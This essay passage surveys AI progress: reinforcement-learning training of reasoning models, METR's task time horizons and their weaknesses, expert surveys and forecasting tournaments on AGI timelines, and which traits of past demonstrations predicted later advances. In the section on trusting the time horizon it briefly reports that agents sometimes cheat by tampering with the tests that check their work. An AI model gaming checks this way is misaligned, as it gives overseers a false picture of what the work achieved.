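OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a model it released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model, R1, in January 2025. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. (DeepSeek also rewarded the right format.) Training then makes each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

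A = (r − average reward)/standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions, including any passage where the model corrected an error. An early version of R1 trained this way improved from 16% to 71% on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, without human solutions to copy.

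If all 16 solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. DQN had the same problem with Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earned a reward. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, as GPT-4's successors did on a growing range of tasks. Irpan had suggested in 2018 that training start with such a model and then apply reinforcement learning.

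Developers soon applied the approach to longer tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in his review of the year that by the end of 2025 reinforcement learning from automatically checkable rewards had become a standard major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2023, *The Anatomy of Autonomy* had asked why academic research on deep reinforcement learning for agents seemed "trapped in games".

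Later models could also read far more text at once, so choosing the right memories mattered less. Coding agents could run their own programs and read the error messages, which gave them a chance to fix a mistake before it affected later steps.

The basic loop changed less than the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which reports tests up to May 2026, still lists ReAct among the scaffolds its testers choose from. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, dates from 2022, before AutoGPT. It remained usable years later, which suggests that GPT-4's unreliability, more than the loop, had been the main obstacle.

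### Measuring agents by the length of the task

METR's time horizon has become the best-known measure of how far agents have come. The testers first pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

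P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's finding that the best public models in early 2026 had a 50% success rate on tasks about 12 hours long and an 80% success rate on tasks an hour and a half long. Both figures fit the curve if b is 2/3, because the odds of success on a task one-eighth as long as the 50% horizon are then 8^(2/3), or 4 to 1, which is 80%.

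If mistakes occurred at random at a constant rate, the same agent would succeed on 92% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours. Agents do worse than that on short tasks, probably because some tasks are hard for them at any length. GPT-5 shows the same pattern. On tasks about as long as its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula for compounding mistakes explains why long tasks are difficult, but it predicts any particular agent's results poorly.

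METR's original paper, published in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or roughly sevenfold growth per year. By early 2026 the horizon had reached about five hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and then about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

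That jump surprised even people who follow the trend closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. By March, Cotra had called these forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Reinforcement learning's contribution to the growth is harder to estimate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, credits it with much of the recent speed and expects slower growth once it takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, and GPT-5 fell well short of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been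 perhaps 50% faster than usual, without any very large jumps.

By summer 2026 the best agents were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR and the research group Epoch AI also released MirrorCode, a set of longer programming tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch estimated that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

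*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader set of tests that METR published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

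### How far to trust the time horizon

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because those tasks would look shorter than they should.

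Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth may have been easier to achieve than it looks on the chart.

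Agents sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the test that checks their work. When METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, according to Metavert.

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are too neat. METR itself points out that they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its professionals start with as little background knowledge as a new employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projections for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's projections come from an index of other benchmarks instead of direct measurements by METR, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible for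 anyone. Even so, gaps that large make it unsafe to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### The right idea at the wrong time

Anyone who expected AutoGPT to run a business in 2023 was overreacting. The evidence was a selection of successes, the first controlled tests found that agents failed at most tasks, and Nakajima's first version of BabyAGI could not act at all. But these failures came largely from unreliable steps, and models were getting more reliable, so it was an underreaction to conclude that a language model in a loop would never do useful work.

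The enthusiasts were right about running language models in a loop, but they often misjudged what would make it work. Many of the projects that followed AutoGPT added more elaborate memory and manager components to models that could not yet stay on task, a problem that better training did more to solve. *The Anatomy of Autonomy* said that planning would probably require better models, which was about the right explanation for the delay but makes its claim that the killer app had already arrived harder to defend.

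The essay's longer forecast erred in the other direction. It compared agents in 2023 to self-driving cars in about 2015, and expected people to hand over some control during the next decade and to reach many AIs per person only in the decade after that. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An AI laboratory is bound to adopt agents early, so most workplaces are probably far below that figure.

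These agents are also less independent than AutoGPT's admirers had imagined. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people at OpenAI had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

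## What surveys and forecasts show about researchers' expectations

Most of the reactions described so far came from people who chose to publish an opinion. Surveys also include researchers who would never write a blog post, and respondents all answer the same questions. Forecasting tournaments and prediction sites score predictions against outcomes, so we can check who was right. But none of these methods can cleanly isolate the effect of one demonstration.

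In a typical survey, researchers estimate when AI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching some goal. The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, which can hide a lot of disagreement. If three researchers put the chance of success by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so the group's 50% date is 2050 even though one of them thinks success by then is very likely and another thinks it is very unlikely. Surveys are also years apart, so a change from one to the next could have many causes.

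Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. One common rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain it will happen would raise the expected penalty to 0.30. Such scoring works best for questions that can be clearly answered within a few years, so most questions in AI tournaments are about test scores.

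Prediction sites such as Metaculus let people revise their forecasts at any time, so the forecasts can shift within weeks of a demonstration. But anyone can take part, so they don't measure what researchers in particular think.

### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey ran in May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

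On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. A smaller group, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, answered 122 years. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 77-year gap seems to come mostly from the wording. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

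The survey can't show whether researchers overreacted or underreacted to AlphaGo, because the answers were so sensitive and no earlier survey had asked the same group the same questions.

The survey's 32 narrower milestones are more useful because we can check some of them. The dates below are those by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Expected | What happened |
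|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Codex wrote working code in 2021 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline on the 57 standard games in 2020 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they have had | 2034 | Apparently not yet |
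| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2026 AI was proving much harder theorems |

The Go question was deliberately hard because it limited practice. Grace and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo had played perhaps 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo Zero later surpassed AlphaGo after 4.9 million games, still about a hundred times Lee's total. The researchers were right to expect that learning from little practice would take much longer to achieve. They were about five years too pessimistic about Atari, but that question set no limit on practice, and Agent57 used an enormous amount.

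### Later surveys

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. The combined forecast of 296 researchers put human-level AI at 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when analysed the same way. One might have expected an earlier date, because the 2019 survey's definition of human-level AI was easier to satisfy, requiring machines to outperform the typical paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks.

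Zhang and colleagues also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. Among the 49 people they could match, the combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. AlphaZero came out between the two surveys, but neither comparison suggests that it made researchers expect human-level AI sooner.

Some narrower forecasts changed. The expected date for an AI-written bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may reflect progress in language models. Researchers apparently noticed that progress without changing their minds about AI as a whole.

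The large change came later, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The paper notes that wording alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years, but wording is unlikely to explain these changes because the two surveys asked largely the same questions.

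The 2022 median was thus about 2060, roughly where it had been in 2016 and 2019. AlphaZero and GPT-3 had both appeared since 2016 without visibly changing the combined date. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so they are the obvious candidates for the cause of the sudden change. If they caused it, many researchers responded more strongly to systems they could easily try than to the GPT-3 paper. The surveys can't confirm this, because they did not isolate the effect of any one system.

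### Forecasting a test score

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI performance on four tests. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that awards cash prizes for accuracy. The hardest test for AI was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on it.

The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% by June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), by Steinhardt, reports that the actual score was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva model and published on the day of the deadline. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress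 was also slightly faster than they expected on recognising actions in videos, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of their error on MMLU but doesn't explain their error on MATH. Steinhardt also hired Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast. One reader pointed to a precedent, the rise in LAMBADA scores from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

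A year later, some forecasts were more accurate. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had registered, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done about as well as he had, while Hypermind's MMLU forecast had again been far too low. Being badly surprised once seems to have helped some forecasters, though two benchmarks are limited evidence.

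### Experts and skilled generalists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or biology, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

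| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but even they had given each result less than a 50% chance. The four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because all four results depended on language models improving. One wrong belief about language models could have caused all four misses.

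Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple extension of the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, expecting far more carbon capture and much cheaper hydrogen by 2024 than the world had. Their low AI forecasts therefore did not come from general pessimism about technology.

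By 2025 some forecasters had become fairly accurate at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks the predictions of 421 survey respondents, half of whom expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the score on one coding test and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. They were much less accurate about annualised revenue, expecting a combined $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

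People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much can be inferred from them. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Doing well in a forecasting tournament is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about general AI.

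Wording is also a problem in long-range questions. In its first report on a new expert panel, in 2025, the institute asked what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) pointed out that this was a strange question. An answer of 25% for "rapid" is a guess that a quarter of the panel will choose that option, which is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance. The institute later revised the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

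### Metaculus after GPT-3, Gato and GPT-4

Metaculus has long asked when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. The tests include the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must pass all the tests and be able to explain its actions. The site's main forecast is a median that gives newer predictions more weight.

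| When people made the forecast | Date they expected |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020, three months after GPT-3 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 2022, a month before Gato | 2036 |
| Spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 | January 2026 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |

The figures from August 2020 to April 2022 come from Leong's (2022) post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* and the discussion below it. Those for early 2020 and spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the latest come from Metaculus.

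After GPT-3, the forecast date moved 18 years earlier, then moved most of the way back within about fourteen months. One participant in the discussion wondered whether forecasters had grown impatient because GPT-4 had not appeared. The swing is hard to justify, because if people could see that their forecast was likely to drift back, they should have changed it straight away. Very few people took part in the early years, so the swing may also reflect the views of a handful of enthusiasts more than any wider change of opinion.

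Gato was DeepMind's attempt at a single agent for many kinds of task. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how one network with a single set of weights could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato represented text, images and actions as tokens, much as GPT-3 did with words, and learned to predict what should come next. It learned most of its skills by imitating recordings of specialised agents rather than by trial and error.

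Some people saw Gato as an early form of general AI. A machine learning practitioner replying to *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* (2022) was unimpressed, because existing programs could already do the same things at least as well. That was a fair description of Gato's abilities, but Gato was still evidence that one network could learn many different skills.

Metaculus's forecast date for AGI was already moving earlier before Gato, though Gato probably added to the shift. The date had dropped by six years in April 2022, and a reader of Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) placed the turning point around December 2021. One forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026 on the news of Gato, having previously doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and games in one system. That was a sensible response to the exact wording of the question, but it is weak evidence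 of how soon AI could do most human work.

The number of forecasters grew from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's 2022 post, so new participants could also have lowered the median without anyone changing their mind. People were bad at predicting these movements, too. On a Metaculus question that closed in late April 2022, the crowd guessed that top forecasters would expect general AI in 2035 when asked that July, but the top forecasters answered 2030.

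The shift after GPT-4 has lasted better. The forecast made then was January 2026, and by June 2026 the expected date had moved about two and a half years later, to 2028. If the 2028 date proves right, that forecast will have been much closer than the one it replaced, October 2042, which will have been 14 years too late. The forecast for a harder version of the question, which also requires advanced robotics, has changed similarly. It fell from 2057 to 2031 in the year up to spring 2023 and stood at 2033 in June 2026.

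### Too low on tests, too early on general AI

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's test scores since 2021, yet researchers have expected general AI too soon since the 1950s. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Sotala, conclude that most past attempts to forecast AI were not very effective. They suggest that one reason may be that the target was vague.

Both patterns can be real because general AI needs every ability, including the last to arrive. Suppose someone expects ten abilities to arrive in 2030, but nine arrive in 2025 and the tenth in 2045. This person was too pessimistic about nine abilities but predicted a machine with all ten 15 years too early. The 2016 survey contains both kinds of error, with forecasts that were too early for laundry and decades too late for mathematics.

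Enthusiasts such as Herbert Simon volunteered most of the famous premature predictions, whereas surveys also include people who would never make such a prediction. The typical date for human-level AI in these surveys has been in the middle of this century, so it is too early to tell whether it is premature.

Forecasters have most clearly underestimated how well language models would do on difficult tests, especially in mathematics, but they have not underestimated everything about AI. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covered 259 questions and found weak evidence that people had expected too much progress. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website of a separate Metaculus AI tournament found no bias in either direction, though the forecasts were barely better than chance. In another review, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for AI questions, compared with 0.25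 for always answering 50%.

### Forecasts in late 2026

AI's progress in mathematics kept surprising people. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

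The panel was also slow to anticipate progress by agents. In April and May 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best agent would complete tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. Yet the same experts' median date for general AI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They gave an 80% chance that it would arrive by then end of the century. Their definition covers only non-physical work, so slow progress in robotics can't explain the late date.

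The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reacted much more strongly to the mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel predicted that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the top experts in every field by 2030.

The researcher Ege Erdil was less persuaded. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued for later dates than many AI forecasters, which Epoch AI attributes largely to his view that test scores are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing people.

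Patel's forecast will be easier to score because it is a definite claim about 2030. Erdil gave an explosion before 2029 a 20% chance, so one would count against his estimate without refuting it. His date is later than Patel's but ten years earlier than the expert panel's, even though full automation is a more demanding goal than the panel's version of general AI.

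## Which features of the demonstrations predicted later progress

No feature of the six demonstrations reliably predicted later progress, though some were much better predictors than others. In the table, "later influence" means how much later systems built on the method, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Program | Improvement with scale | Tasks without retuning | Built-in human knowledge | Simulator or score needed | Known failures | Popularity | Later influence |
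|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Steady, with network size and practice | 1 | Little at first, expert features later | Both | Endgame technique | High among backgammon players | Large, after about 20 years |
| MC-AIXI | Steady, with practice and search | Few (9 small problems, most with their own settings) | Little, but simplified observations | Score only | Images, audio, long memory | Low | Small |
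| DQN | Hardly measured | 49, one network each | Little | Both | Montezuma's Revenge | High | Large |
| AlphaZero | Strong, with training and search | 3, one network each | Rules and tree search | Both, and both exact | Few known at the time | High | Large where computers can check results |
| GPT-3 | Smooth across eight models | Dozens, one network | Little, but learned from human text | Neither | Comparing two texts | Low at first | Very large |
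| AutoGPT and BabyAGI | None shown | Almost any, unreliably | Prompts and a fixed loop | Neither | Repetition, invented facts | Very high | Hard to separate from better models |

### Improvement with scale

TD-Gammon played substantially better with a larger network and more training, and GPT-3 extended a smooth curve that OpenAI had measured on smaller models. Large advances eventually followed both. Judged by these two cases alone, improvement with scale looks like an excellent sign of later progress.

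MC-AIXI also improved with scale, but no comparable progress followed. Veness and colleagues found that 1,000 simulations per move were enough for good play on most of the smaller problems, so extra search soon stopped helping. More simulations make better use of a program's predictions but can't improve the predictions. MC-AIXI's predictions came from context trees, which had no practical way to represent an image.

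A careful reader in 2010 could have predicted that MC-AIXI would fail on images as it stood, because its team had warned about them. But the team also suggested that the trees could use the answers to yes-or-no questions about the past, such as whether a ghost had recently appeared on the left, instead of the most recent bits. Good questions might have removed the limit, and nobody knew how soon someone would find a way to learn them. The reader therefore could not have predicted that researchers would abandon the design instead of repairing it.

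Two methods can both improve with computation and still have very different ceilings. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the reinforcement learning of language models with a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is performance, C is computation, R₀ is the starting performance and A is the ceiling. M is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and achieves half of its possible gain with 10 units of computation. The second has a ceiling of 90% but needs 100 units to achieve half of its possible gain.

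| Computation | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 100 | 56% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 84% |

A small demonstration would favour the first method, which is worse in the long run. Khatri and colleagues found that real training methods level off at different levels of performance. For stable methods, they could extrapolate from smaller runs, and they successfully predicted the performance of a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that performance usually levels off only after more computation than most researchers can afford. Its own extrapolations, to as much as twice the computation, were very reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

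### How far results in games extrapolate

Jones (2021) asked in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* whether results on a small problem could predict results on a larger one. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

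Over most of the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9 × 9 board, perfect play took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days and a 13 × 13 board about 300 days.

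Jones could accurately predict results on larger Hex boards from results on smaller ones. The results showed no sudden jumps as computation or board size increased. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly regular improvement in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. All of these games have clear winners, though, and Jones's predictions stayed within a single game.

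An agent's score in a video game can rise suddenly even if its skill improves smoothly. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game. An agent must learn to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10 points, but needs little more skill to score 15 or 20. Instead of using raw scores, they rated each agent by the least computation that could produce its score, and found that this measure followed smooth scaling laws in all the games they tested.

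Even with these laws, the training needed for one task was a poor guide to the training needed for another. To use computation efficiently, a network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on recognising handwritten digits. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large network would need about 10,000 times as much practice as a person to score 20 points in StarPilot. They acknowledged that the comparison is unfair, because people already know how to recognise objects.

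Their measure also can't predict scores that no agent has yet reached. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) got around this by turning single-player games into contests. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels, and the one with the higher score wins each level. Elo ratings calculated from the results extrapolated much better than scores.

Researchers used small runs to predict the performance of runs with up to 100 times the computation in StarPilot and in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. The largest Craftax agent rated somewhat below its forecast. An agent with the forecast rating would have beaten it about 61% of the time.

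In Craftax, contrary to the usual pattern, a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one at a certain amount of computation. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were giving up fighting to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network could practise more for the same computation. The researchers doubt that a single law will cover every environment.

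### Breadth and the need for a simulator

The number of tasks a program could attempt was a poor predictor of its influence. TD-Gammon played one game but influenced later systems far more than MC-AIXI, which learned nine. AutoGPT would attempt almost anything but was unreliable.

Testing a method on many tasks was most useful for ruling out the possibility that its success depended on one unusual task. Nobody could be sure how much of TD-Gammon's success came from backgammon's dice. DQN succeeded on dozens of games, which made it much less likely that its success depended on the peculiarities of one game, although all of them were Atari games.

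Training a system with more computation does not necessarily enable it to do a wider range of tasks. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half as much as GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero learned only Go, while GPT-3 learned from text containing examples of many tasks.

Whether a method needed a simulator or a score was probably the best predictor of where it would spread. DQN and AlphaZero needed huge amounts of practice and a reliable score, and their successors did best in games and other tasks that offered both. Tesauro had anticipated this limitation in 1995 with the example of financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from. GPT-3 needed neither a simulator nor a score, and its approach spread furthest.

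Such a requirement can become easier to meet. Once language models could write code and proofs, developers could use automatic checks as rewards. Someone in 2018 could have inferred from the table that office work would be difficult for DQN's method, but not that a text predictor would make it easier to approach.

### Stated limits, headline scores and popularity

The limitations that teams reported predicted later progress better than their scores did. DQN's human-level results on 29 games gave little idea of what the remaining games would require. Its designers' remarks about Montezuma's Revenge were a better guide, since later agents needed better ways to explore before they could master that game. The GPT-3 team expected pure text prediction to reach a limit and suggested ways to go beyond it, which developers later used. Tesauro thought that games without dice would need some other source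 of randomness, and AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its choice of moves.

None of these warnings included an estimate of when the problem would be solved. Programs took more than three years after the *Nature* paper to master Montezuma's Revenge, and more than twenty after Tesauro's article to master Go. Some reported weaknesses were also less serious than they looked, such as GPT-3's failure to compare word meanings, which a better prompt partly fixed. Teams can also report only the failures they know about. KataGo had been superhuman for years before anyone discovered that it could lose to the ring trick. Finally, warnings that came true are easy to pick out in hindsight.

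Popularity predicted very little. AutoGPT drew the fastest public response of the six, but the progress that followed came mainly from better models. GPT-3 drew little attention in its first few weeks but became the most influential. DQN and AlphaZero were popular and influential, while MC-AIXI was neither. Popularity can also help cause progress by attracting money and staff. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on thousands of chips made by Google, which had bought the company soon after DQN's first results.

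### Sutton's case for computation

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed. Adding their own knowledge then seems the best way to improve a program, and it helps for a while, but in the long run it makes the program more complicated and less able to benefit from faster computers.

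One of Sutton's examples is Deep Blue, which used massive search to beat Kasparov in 1997. Another is a 1970s speech recognition competition in which statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

Several cases fit this argument. Expert features raised TD-Gammon to master level, which is the short-term benefit Sutton describes. AlphaGo Zero later became stronger than its predecessors without training on human games. DQN learned its own features and beat programs with hand-made ones. Recently, Zheng and colleagues took a simple learning method from 2016, gave it about 34 times as much practice as the previous record holder had, and raised the best published Craftax score from 20.6% to 54.0%.

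MC-AIXI fits this pattern less well, because it combined search with learning and had little knowledge of any particular game, yet it led to no comparable line of systems. Sutton could reply that context trees do not scale. That seems true, but it makes his advice hard to apply until someone knows which methods will scale.

GPT-3 looks like Sutton's best example in one respect, because OpenAI changed little except the amount of computation and data. However, GPT-3 learned almost everything from human writing, and Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Fortune (2025) quotes a podcast host recalling that Sutton had called language models a "dead end". Developers have added reinforcement learning since GPT-3, so models also learn from their own attempts, which is closer to what Sutton had in mind.

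The argument is also little help in predicting when a method will succeed. Sutton says that much more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but TD-Gammon's approach took about twenty years to return to prominence.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned against treating every improvement in AI as a step towards human-like intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied the warning to Deep Blue, GPT-3 and IBM's question-answering system Watson, all of which people had described as steps towards much more general AI.

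Mitchell also explained why impressive demonstrations mislead people. We tend to assume that a task we find hard must also be hard for a machine, and that a machine that can do it must be close to doing everything else. Go takes people years to master, but computers mastered it long before they could play charades, which most people find easy.

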